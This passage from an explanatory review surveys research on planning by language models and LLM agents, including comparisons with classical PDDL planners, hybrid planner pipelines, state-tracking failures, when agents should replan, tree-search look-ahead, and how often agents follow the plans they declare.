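Random names hurt the weaker models more. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its successes and GPT-4.1 lost all of them, but Gemini lost only 6%. Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised a familiar puzzle behind the random names, for example by noticing that the actions amounted to pushing boxes around a grid. It did this in Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never in the other four domains. Yet it lost a net seven tasks in each group of four domains, so remembering familiar puzzles probably doesn't explain most of its success.

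The language models needed far more computing resources than the classical planners. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs over 1,000 GiB of memory, at least 125 times the planners' limit. The planners typically finished in seconds and used orders of magnitude less energy. For anyone who already has a task in PDDL, a classical planner is usually the better choice. The comparison covers only satisficing planning, where any valid plan counts, and Corrêa and colleagues say classical planners still have a decisive advantage when the plan must be optimal.

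### Long plans that need no search

A model may write a plan of several hundred steps without comparing any alternatives. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up, a well-known procedure that works for any number of blocks. The model has to keep careful track of where each block is, but it never has to choose between two promising courses of action.

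In *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space*, researchers had GPT-6 Astra, a much newer OpenAI model, write such a procedure for each domain, as a set of rules that a small program then followed. One copy of Astra proposed the rules, and another looked for tasks on which they would fail. Formal checks confirmed that the rules would always stop running and that they solved the training tasks.

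For seven of the eight domains in Corrêa and colleagues' comparison, the resulting rules do no search, yet they solved all 90 of the competition's own test tasks in each of the seven. A language model that succeeds in those domains may therefore have found a good procedure instead of searching.

Sokoban, where one bad push can ruin a puzzle, is the exception. The program's rules for Sokoban mark certain decisions where it tries one option and, if that fails, returns to try another. These rules solved 40 of the 90 Sokoban tasks, while the best classical planner in the study solved 46.

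A second collection of tasks shows the same contrast more clearly:

| Domains in the second collection | Tasks solved with Astra's rules | Tasks solved by the best classical planner overall |
|---|---|---|
| 23 domains where the rules don't search | 676 of 690 | 531 of 690 |
| 10 domains where the rules search | 183 of 300 | 237 of 300 |

Learned rules outperformed the classical planner on problems where they could avoid search, but did worse than it on the rest. This fits Jonsson and Backstrom's proof that no small, fast rule can handle every planning problem.

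Most of the search-free rule sets cost only about $1 to $2.50 in model use, and the program solved most tasks within a second. Astra learned nearly all of these rule sets from tasks with at most 65 objects, but the test tasks had up to 19,615. As in amortised planning, the heavy computation happened once, before the program had to act. The experiment doesn't show how well Astra would do if it had to write each plan itself.

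### Planning in written reasoning

The most successful language models in Corrêa and colleagues' test write long reasoning before they give a plan. A model can use this reasoning to try an action, identify that it leads to a dead end, and try another, and it is planning explicitly if it does so. A model that answers directly can't do this because it has to keep each action it writes.

But written reasoning can help in other ways. A model may use the text to record the current state while it follows a fixed procedure, or to carry out more steps of calculation than fit into one pass. A validated plan doesn't show which of these happened. Gemini wrote much more reasoning for tasks with random names, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens. It may have been examining more possibilities, or it may only have needed more text to keep track of meaningless names.

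A direct test would restrict a single model's reasoning and measure how much its score fell. Comparing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 doesn't do this, because the two models differ in training as well as in how much they write.

Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four language models 50 planning tasks described in ordinary language. Ten of the tasks had no solution. They tested each model on every task with six kinds of prompt, including a plain request for a plan and an instruction to reason step by step. They checked the answers against PDDL files that they did not show the models.

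Asking three of the four models to reason or write an outline before answering raised their success on the 40 solvable tasks by up to 20 percentage points, or eight tasks. None of the gains remained statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The fourth model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, did no better with any of the alternative prompts than with the plain request.

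One of the prompts, Tree of Thoughts, has the model generate several continuations and search among them. It used roughly ten times as many tokens as the plain request, and another prompt that used fewer tokens than Tree of Thoughts did at least as well. Adding search may help little if the model generates poor options or evaluates them poorly.

These results are weak evidence against written planning in general, because the experiment was small and telling a model to reason is different from training it to reason well. Success did vary more between models than between prompts.

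The models did much worse on impossible tasks, recognising fewer than 10% of them, though they almost never gave up on a solvable one. In 2024, o1-preview had done somewhat better, recognising 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. Showing that no plan exists means ruling out every sequence of actions, whereas finding a plan takes only one sequence that works. A thorough search can rule them all out with enough time and memory. Sometimes a short argument is enough, such as pointing out that no road leaves Paris, but a model can't reach that conclusion just by proposing more routes.

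### Handing the search to a planner

Language models can also leave the search to a classical planner. This combines the model's ability to understand an ordinary request with the planner's reliability. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, built a system that works as follows:

1. A language model reads the request and lists the objects, goals and constraints.
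2. It turns the list into PDDL.
3. A classical planner looks for a plan, and other tools report any errors.
4. The model chooses a repair routine, such as one that corrects the PDDL syntax, and the planner tries again. The system allows up to four rounds of generation and repair.
5. The model translates the finished plan back into ordinary language.

La Malfa and colleagues compared this system with the same models working alone. The table below shows the percentage of tasks solved. The first four rows come from PlanBench, and the last two come from Google's Natural Plan benchmark, where the main difficulty is satisfying several constraints at once.

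| Tasks | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100.0 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Blocksworld, disguised names | 33.3 | 100.0 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Logistics, disguised names | 7.3 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 97.3 |
| Scheduling meetings in calendars | 82.9 | 85.3 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| Planning trips | 5.3 | 3.3 | 98.4 | 98.0 |

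The planner greatly improved GPT-5.4's results on PlanBench but made almost no difference to Gemini's, which were already close to perfect. How much a separate planner helps therefore depends heavily on the model and on how hard the tasks are for it.

GPT-5.4's low scores call for caution because the smaller, older GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on the same four PlanBench sets without a planner, compared with about 28% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 may have scored lower because it wrote less reasoning under this experiment's settings. If so, letting it reason for longer might also have produced part of the improvement seen with the planner.

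The scoring was also imperfect, because GPT-5-mini, rather than a validator, judged whether each answer matched a reference solution. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores for a set of tasks varied by up to 12 percentage points. That variation is too small to explain the large gains on PlanBench, but it could easily account for the small differences elsewhere. GPT-5.4's trip-planning scores may be especially misleading. The benchmark counts a travel day as a day in both places, but La Malfa and colleagues found that GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini counted it only towards the place of departure.

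Adding a planner can make results worse. On Sokoban puzzles with very long corridors, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 78% alone and 20% with the planner, although GPT-5-mini improved from about 13% to 34%. The planner can solve only the task that the model has written down. If the model omits the rule that a truck must be in the same city as a package to load it, the planner could send the truck to London and load a package that is still in Paris. A validator using the same faulty PDDL would accept this plan.

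The repeated repairs also make such systems expensive, because a large model has to choose each one. In *Training the Orchestrator*, Mangannavar, Dugar and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to choose them instead, using examples from earlier runs in which the repairs had led to a valid plan. They report that it succeeded at least as often as GPT-5-mini in the same role and cut the cost of choosing repairs from $0.18 to $0.004 per task. Learning replaced deliberation about what to repair next, but the system still relied on a classical planner to find the plan.

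### Losing track of the state

A classical planner also calculates the exact state after every action, so some of the benefit of adding one may come from tracking the state accurately rather than from search.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied what happens when a language model has to keep these records itself. Their agent wrote down its view of the world after each action, and they compared this with the true state in a simulator. In one environment, where the agent moved objects between rooms and containers, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with five things to track and always failed with 20 or more. More detailed tests showed that the change from success to failure happened at about 14.

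In 71% to 78% of the failures that Song and Cai analysed, depending on the model and environment, the agent's written record of the environment became unreliable before its first invalid action, typically two steps earlier. In the object-moving environment, Claude's record was on average 84% accurate three steps before that action and 39% accurate when it happened. Better search wouldn't have helped much by then, because the agent would have been comparing plans that started from an incorrect state.

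Song and Cai compare this sudden failure to water boiling, but their method may make it look more sudden than it is. They chose the object-moving environment for their main tests partly because pilot runs had already shown a sharp drop there. They also doubled the number of things to track at each stage, which can make a steady decline look abrupt. Still, success also fell steeply in two other environments, which involved navigating through doors and using software tools in the right order.

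They also claim that stronger models fail later, but their measurements don't clearly support this. GPT-4o mini could track about 19 things, and the larger GPT-4o about 16. All the models they tested were small or fairly old. Gemini 3.1 Pro has produced valid plans of more than 200 steps, which suggests that newer models can track far more, at least when they receive the whole task at the start and can check their work before answering.

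Poor tracking also seems to have hurt the models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a complete plan. When agents acted one step at a time and a single invalid action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%. Acting step by step shouldn't have been harder, because an agent could have written a complete plan first and then carried it out, or asked for the current state before each action. But the agents took actions far more often than they checked the state, and most of their failures came from trying an action that was no longer possible.

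## Language-model agents with and without a planning step

An agent that acts one step at a time can see the result of each action before it chooses the next, whereas an agent that writes a complete plan first has to anticipate every result. This difference matters more for language-model agents, which often can't know what a search or a web page will return, than for agents that solve puzzles with fixed rules.

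A language model becomes an agent when a program connects it to tools, such as a search engine or a code interpreter. The program gives the model a task and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then reads all the text so far and writes its next request. This repeats until the model gives a final answer.

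Suppose a company asks an agent which supplier can deliver 50 boxes by Friday at the lowest price. Developers can organise the work in three main ways:

| Design | How the agent works | If one price page fails to load |
|---|---|---|
| Act step by step | It finds the suppliers, reads the list, then chooses what to look up next | It sees the error and can look elsewhere |
| Plan fully, then execute | It writes the whole sequence first (find suppliers, check stock, get prices, compare), and the program carries it out | It compares the remaining prices |
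| Plan fully, replan when needed | It writes the same sequence, but the program returns to the model when something goes wrong | It revises the rest of the plan |

The best-known step-by-step design is ReAct, in which the model writes reasoning before each action. Researchers don't agree on whether this is planning. *Learning When to Plan* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2025) treats ReAct as planning before every action, while *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) uses it as a baseline that has no explicit plan. Either description can be right, because the reasoning may compare possible futures or only comment on the last result.

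### What a complete plan saves

Step-by-step agents use many tokens because they keep rereading their own history. Suppose the instructions take 2,000 tokens and each of ten tool calls adds 500. A step-by-step agent reads the growing text eleven times, for a total of 49,500 tokens. An agent that plans once reads 2,000 tokens to write the plan and 7,000 to write its answer, 9,000 in all. If it also has to replan after the fourth and seventh calls, its total rises to 18,500, a little over a third of the step-by-step agent's. Ganapavarapu and Patel (2026) report in *MCP-Cosmos* that about 90% of their step-by-step agent's tokens were text it read rather than text it wrote.

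*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and third designs on questions that require several lookups in a database or document collection. The agents that wrote a complete plan, and replanned only when necessary, performed as well as the step-by-step agents and used two to three times fewer tokens. This held for longer chains of lookups, questions with more branches, and tools of varying reliability.

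Questions like these suit complete plans. An agent asked "Where was the director of this film born?" can plan both lookups in order before it knows the director's name. An agent looking for a mug in an unfamiliar kitchen can't write such a definite plan, because where it looks next depends on what it has already found. Otani and colleagues limit their recommendation to well-defined data tasks. They also count both designs as planning, so their result is about how far ahead to plan rather than whether to plan.

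### Learning when to plan

Paglieri and colleagues studied how often an agent should make a new plan. They define the benefit of planning at a given moment as the expected improvement in future reward:

$$A_{\text{plan}} = \mathbb{E}\left[V(\text{new plan}) - V(\text{old plan})\right]$$

Here V is the reward the agent can expect if it follows a plan from its present situation. The agent should make a new plan only if this benefit exceeds the cost:

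$$C_{\text{plan}} = C_{\text{tokens}} + C_{\text{latency}} + C_{\text{noise}}$$

The first two drawbacks of planning are the text the agent has to generate and the resulting delay. The third is that an agent that replans often may keep switching plans, for instance by abandoning a half-finished tool to look for food and then going back to the tool. Paglieri and colleagues model this effect as k × f × (1 − Q), where k is a constant, f is how often the agent plans, and Q is the average quality of its plans on a scale from 0 to 1.

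Suppose a new plan is worth 2 points, its tokens subtract 0.5, and there is no delay. With k = 10 and Q = 0.7, noise subtracts 3 points for an agent that plans at every step and 0.75 for one that plans every four steps. Planning then loses 1.5 points for the first agent and gains 0.75 for the second. If better training raised Q to 0.95, noise would subtract only 0.5 points for the first agent, and planning at every step would become worthwhile. An agent therefore has a reason to keep to its plan even when planning causes no delay, but this reason weakens as its plans improve.

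They tested the idea in two environments that pause while the agent thinks. One is a network of points, where the agent must find a target but can see only nearby points. The other is Crafter, a simple survival game in which the agent gathers food and materials, makes tools and fights monsters, and can eventually mine a diamond. They prompted Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, to plan at every step, less often, or never, and ran each version 100 times.

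Planning at intervals worked best in both environments. In Crafter, the best interval was four steps. The agent that planned at every step used more tokens and did worse. In the network, it also retraced its path more than the others. Prompts that told the model to plan "when necessary" didn't work reliably, and the model often fell into a fixed pattern.

Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, to choose when to plan. The larger model played 1,024 games of Crafter, planning at intervals of between 2 and 12 steps. One copy of the smaller model learned to imitate both the plans and the actions, and another learned only the actions. The first copy got further in the game, even though both trained on the same actions. The researchers then trained both copies with reinforcement learning, which rewarded progress and could also penalise the tokens used for plans.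 The agent learns from these rewards when a plan is worth writing, without calculating the formula.

The planning agent learned from less experience and did better early in the game. It also learned to follow a plan for several steps and replan when circumstances changed. But both agents levelled off at about the same performance. Paglieri and colleagues attribute this to survival skills that neither had mastered, such as finding water and building shelter, and think further progress would need more training than they could run. Planning made learning faster here, as it did in several of the game experiments, but there is no evidence that it raised the level the agent could reach.

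None of the trained agents planned at a fixed interval, so the experiment also doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing *when* to plan. When the researchers skipped the imitation stage and used reinforcement learning alone, the agent with the option to plan did worst of all. They suspect that an 8-billion-parameter model can't write useful plans without first seeing good examples. If so, planning may help a more capable model even when it doesn't help a weaker one.

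### Planning further ahead instead of more often

In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning*, Deng, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter model, SR²AM, to decide at each turn whether to make a new plan, continue with an old one or act directly. A plan describes the current situation, a proposed action, the state that action should lead to, the next action, and so on. The model writes the plan as part of its reasoning and so serves as its own world model.

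To create training examples for SR²AM, the researchers collected the written reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-V3.2, as it solved problems with tools. Another model marked the turns that needed a plan and reconstructed each plan in the required format. The researchers trained SR²AM on 10,787 such examples, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. A plan in this format normally describes only one course of action, so any comparison between alternatives has to happen in the less structured reasoning around it.

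During reinforcement learning, the average planning horizon grew by 22.8%, while the share of turns with a plan grew by only 2.0 percentage points:

| Type of turn | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| No plan | 15.6% | 13.6% |
| Plan of one step | 79.1% | 71.5% |
| Plan of two or more steps | 5.3% | 14.9% |

Most plans were still one step long, although a single step in a plan can cover several real actions. The planning horizon grew most for science questions and least for web searches, where results are harder to predict.

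SR²AM's accuracy rose from 66.6% to 72.8% over the same period, but this doesn't show that longer plans caused the improvement. Reinforcement learning may also have improved the model's reasoning and use of tools. A direct test would limit the trained model to one-step plans and measure how much its accuracy fell.

Deng and colleagues did test the parts of the design separately before reinforcement learning, by removing each from the training examples:

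| Training examples | Accuracy | Reasoning tokens per task |
|---|---|---|
| Complete design | 66.6% | 4,925 |
| Without the structure of actions and predicted states | 65.2% | 4,602 |
| Without the option to skip planning | 65.2% | 5,451 |
| Without free-form reasoning | 46.8% | 1,188 |
| DeepSeek's original reasoning, with no added plans | 65.3% | 3,844 |

The structured plans made little difference, and the 1.4-point gap could easily be chance, since the test used 330 questions with three attempts at each. Free-form reasoning mattered far more, and it may itself contain planning. The result is weak evidence for adding a special planning format, and it doesn't show how much the model needs to consider possible futures in some form.

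The format looked more valuable during longer training. In an earlier 8-billion-parameter version, the self-regulated model reached 56.2% after 400 steps of reinforcement learning, compared with 47.6% for the same base model reasoning freely, and used 34% fewer reasoning tokens. The freely reasoning model wrote so much that it ran out of space in 22% of its attempts. But the self-regulated model had first been trained on worked examples. When Deng and colleagues trained both kinds of model on examples from the same teacher, without reinforcement learning, the self-regulated model's advantage was only 1.2 to 3.5 points.

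The clearest benefit of planning may be shorter reasoning. Across 11 benchmarks, the 30-billion-parameter SR²AM used about half as many reasoning tokens as MiroThinker, a model of the same size with unconstrained reasoning, and scored slightly lower (71.3% versus 74.2%).

### Is step-by-step reasoning greedy?

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* treats step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, which scores every available action and takes the one with the highest score. It argues against such policies with three propositions, which the delivery robot can illustrate.

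The first concerns a robot that scores "left" above "right" at a junction. We can design a building where left leads nowhere and right leads, one move later, to a reward of M. The robot goes left and gets nothing, so it loses M, which can be as large as we like.

The second extends this to beam search, which keeps a fixed number of partial routes and ranks them by their scores so far. If the robot keeps eight routes, we can add nine dead-end corridors that all score higher than the correct turn. The robot then discards the correct route at the first junction, before it has seen any reward. If it keeps more routes, we can cause the same failure by adding more corridors.

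According to the third proposition, a little look-ahead is enough in such buildings. If the robot simulates each turn and the move after it, it finds the reward M on the right and goes there.

The proofs are correct, but they rest on a strong assumption. The paper explicitly allows scores that are poor estimates of long-run value and contain no information about future reward, so we can fix the robot's scores first and then design a building where they fail. The planner, by contrast, gets an accurate simulator of whichever building we design. A language model that had read a description of the building might score "right" higher because it leads to the reward. The propositions show that no fixed set of local scores works everywhere, but they don't show that a trained model's scores are local.

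The same method also defeats planners with a limited horizon, as the paper proves in an appendix. If an agent looks k steps ahead in a task of H steps, someone can place each reward just beyond its view. If R is the largest possible reward for one step, the agent can lose at least

$$R \times \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. An agent that looks three steps ahead in a 21-step task can lose five times the largest reward. So in the worst case, short searches also need scores that say something about the more distant future.

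Written reasoning is also probably not always greedy in this sense, since a model can use it to compare options before acting. Experiments are needed to determine whether models do this often enough.

### Adding look-ahead to an agent

The paper's method, FLARE, adds Monte Carlo tree search to a language-model agent. The model generates a limited number of candidate actions, and the program simulates sequences up to three steps long by default. The model then scores whole sequences by comparing them with one another. The agent carries out only one action before it searches again.

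In the main tests, an agent answered questions by following links through a large database of facts. The researchers gave the agent a section of the database that always contained a route to the answer, so missing information couldn't cause a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over four language models and two existing agent programs.

| Set of questions | Best next step | Beam search | Short look-ahead | FLARE |
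|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWQ | 59.8 | 63.3 | 66.5 | 71.8 |
| WebQSP | 78.2 | 81.8 | 84.7 | 89.9 |
| GrailQA | 76.5 | 79.0 | 81.6 | 87.8 |

The researchers also looked at cases where the highest-scoring first link led away from the answer. The agent that took the best next step chose the misleading link in 56% of these cases and recovered from only 5% of its first errors. FLARE chose it in 18% and recovered from 30%. When the researchers forced every agent to make the correct first choice, the agents performed about equally well, which is good evidence that the first choice caused much of the difference.

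But the main diagnostic experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 that hadn't been trained to reason at length. It may choose greedily where current models would not.

FLARE's average gain over choosing the best next step was about 11 points for Llama 8B and 12 for GPT-4o, a much stronger model, so greater ability didn't reduce the benefit of search within this range. Llama 8B with FLARE beat GPT-4o without it in five of six comparisons. But all four models date from 2024, so the results don't cover later models trained with reinforcement learning to reason.

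One result from the household tasks in ALFWorld suggests that reinforcement learning can replace much of the added search. A ReAct agent succeeded in 61.3% of tasks, and adding FLARE's search raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained through reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without any added search. The paper describes this agent as having partial look-ahead, so training may have taught it to plan in its written reasoning rather than made planning unnecessary.

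### Whether agents follow the plans they declare

An agent may write a good plan and then not follow it. Oota and colleagues tested this with three open models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, on household tasks, web browsing and software repair. Each model wrote a plan, then acted as an ordinary ReAct agent with that plan in its prompt. A program checked whether the agent carried out all the steps in the planned order.

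| Benchmark | Attempts that followed the plan, by model |
|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 22–27% |
| Mind2Web (web browsing) | 28–45% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 12–25% |
| WebArena (web browsing) | 42–68% |

Agents followed longer plans less often. In ALFWorld, they followed 37% to 50% of plans with four or five steps, but only 5% to 21% of those with six or seven. Some decline is inevitable because a plan counts as followed only if the agent completes every step in order. An agent with an 80% chance of completing each step in order would follow a five-step plan 33% of the time and a ten-step plan 11% of the time.

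The measure is also uncertain, because the program's judgments agreed only modestly with those of two people who assessed 100 of the attempts, and the two people agreed no better with each other. Departing from a plan may be sensible. An agent that plans to search the cupboard and then the fridge should skip the fridge if it finds the apple in the cupboard. The results show that a declared plan poorly predicts what the agent will do, but they don't show how often the agent was wrong to abandon it.

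Oota and colleagues then built programs that enforce different kinds of plan. One carries out a fixed plan, another revises the plan after each step, and a hierarchical version divides the task into subgoals and assigns them to separate workers. A search version writes several plans, tries each in a separate attempt, and has a judge choose the best result. The table gives DeepSeek's success rates.

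| Benchmark | ReAct | ReAct with a plan in the prompt | Fixed plan | Revised after each step | Hierarchical | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 44.0% | 48.0% | 55.6% | 63.3% | 84.0% | 91.8% |
| Mind2Web | 5.8% | 3.8% | 4.8% | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 38.4% | 36.0% | 37.2% | 39.5% | 44.2% | 40.0% |
| WebArena | 45.5% | 47.2% | 37.2% | 38.9% | 53.7% | 58.0% |

Adding a plan to the prompt had little effect. Across three models and four benchmarks, it raised the success rate in six of the twelve combinations and lowered it in the other six, by at most 4.4 percentage points. Revising the plan after each step beat a fixed plan in seven of the twelve, so neither design was generally better.

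Enforcing a suitable plan sometimes helped a great deal, but the rise from 48% to 92% in ALFWorld exaggerates the value of planning because the search version gets several attempts at each task, while ReAct gets one. With three retries, the hierarchical version reached 96%, more than search. Its 84% on the first attempt is better evidence that organising the work helped, though the separate workers may also have helped by giving the model smaller problems to solve.

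The models weren't good at choosing among these designs. An agent that chose one for each task did worse than the best single design in 11 of the 12 combinations. Extra reasoning before the choice didn't reliably help, and it lowered DeepSeek's success in WebArena from 46% to 38%. Examples of good choices improved results in some cases. These results fit the finding of Paglieri and colleagues that models struggle to decide when to plan unless they are trained to.

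A plan that looks good may not work well. A language model's grades of the ALFWorld plans had almost no relation to whether the agent succeeded. Of DeepSeek's five kinds of plan, search plans received the lowest grades but led to the most successes.

### Whether stronger models need less scaffolding

Developers often call the program around a model its scaffolding. It may include a planner, a simulator or a separate checker. If a stronger model can do these jobs itself, those parts may become useless or even harmful.

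Ganapavarapu and Patel tested this by running the same agents with different models on 24 tasks, each requiring tools from two or three online services. A ReAct agent called the real tools and responded to their results. The other agents first planned with a simulator, a language model that predicts what each tool would return, and then carried out the finished plan without revising it. Some built the plan step by step from simulated results, and others used Monte Carlo tree search.

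The scores below are out of 100 and combine task completion, tool choice and the organisation of the work. The ranges cover three simulators.

| Agent | With gpt-oss-120b | With Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| ReAct, using the real tools | 36.1 | 56.6 |
| Planning with a simulator, then executing | 36.4–42.4 | 49.3–52.1 |
| Tree search with a simulator, then executing | 30.1–44.8 | 36.0–38.7 |

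Most of the planning agents beat ReAct with the weaker model, gpt-oss-120b, but ReAct beat them all with the stronger model, Claude. This is the most direct evidence here that a better model can make a separate planner unnecessary, but it comes from only 24 tasks. The tree-search agents with Claude averaged fewer than two real tool calls per task, although every task involved at least two services. They may therefore have scored badly because they stopped too early, rather than because search is useless to a strong model.

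The agents differed in more than whether they planned. The ReAct agents could respond to real errors, whereas the planning agents had to carry on when a prediction proved wrong. A planner that could revise its plan might have done better. The strong ReAct agent resembles Brooks's robots, which looked at the world instead of predicting it. This agent made about 30 tool calls per task, compared with seven for the weaker ReAct agent, and took more than three times as long.

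Ganapavarapu and Patel conclude that stronger models need world models even more, because stronger models explore so widely without them. To measure this, they add a score for efficient execution, on which the best planning agent gets 61.5 and ReAct gets 52.9. But this score depends partly on the number of tool calls, and the agent with the most calls automatically gets zero for that part. Planning saved tool calls but not tokens. With Claude, ReAct used about 99,000 tokens per task, and the agents with general-purpose simulators used between 99,000 and 124,000.

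The value of predicting an action's result before taking it depends on what the agent's tools do. An agent that only looks up prices can try 30 searches with little risk. If it can also place orders or delete files, it may make some mistakes it can't undo, so predicting the result first becomes more valuable. The study leaves such tools to future work.

Other comparisons give mixed results. La Malfa and colleagues found that a classical planner greatly improved one recent model's scores but did almost nothing for another that was already close to perfect. FLARE helped GPT-4o as much as it helped a far smaller model. The results may differ because training in long reasoning reduces the need for an external planner more than size alone does. But none of these studies varied size and reasoning training separately, so this remains a guess.

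An agent can plan without an external planner. SR²AM has no separate planner but still wrote a plan in 86% of its turns after reinforcement learning. A strong ReAct agent may also compare actions in its written reasoning.

### Planning modes in coding agents

Some commercial coding agents offer a planning mode, in which the agent reads the existing code and proposes a plan that a person can correct or approve before the agent changes any files. The fact that developers offer this mode and programmers use it is weak evidence that the agent needs a plan to write good code, because the plan also lets a person correct a misunderstanding with one sentence instead of a rewrite of several files.

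After reinforcement learning, Paglieri and colleagues' planning agent could follow plans that a person wrote during the game, such as an instruction to enter a cave and seal the entrance with stone. With this help, it mined a diamond in the best of 20 games. No agent had done this alone, even in the best of 100. The person contributed knowledge that the agent lacked, so the result shows the value of a good plan more than the agent's ability to make one.

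The agent also had to learn to follow instructions it hadn't written. Before reinforcement learning, it sometimes ignored a plan to mine stone and attacked nearby monsters instead. A person who approves a coding agent's plan relies on the same ability. The low rates that Oota and colleagues found in software repair suggest that approving a plan gives limited control over what an agent does unless the surrounding program enforces the plan or someone checks the work against it.
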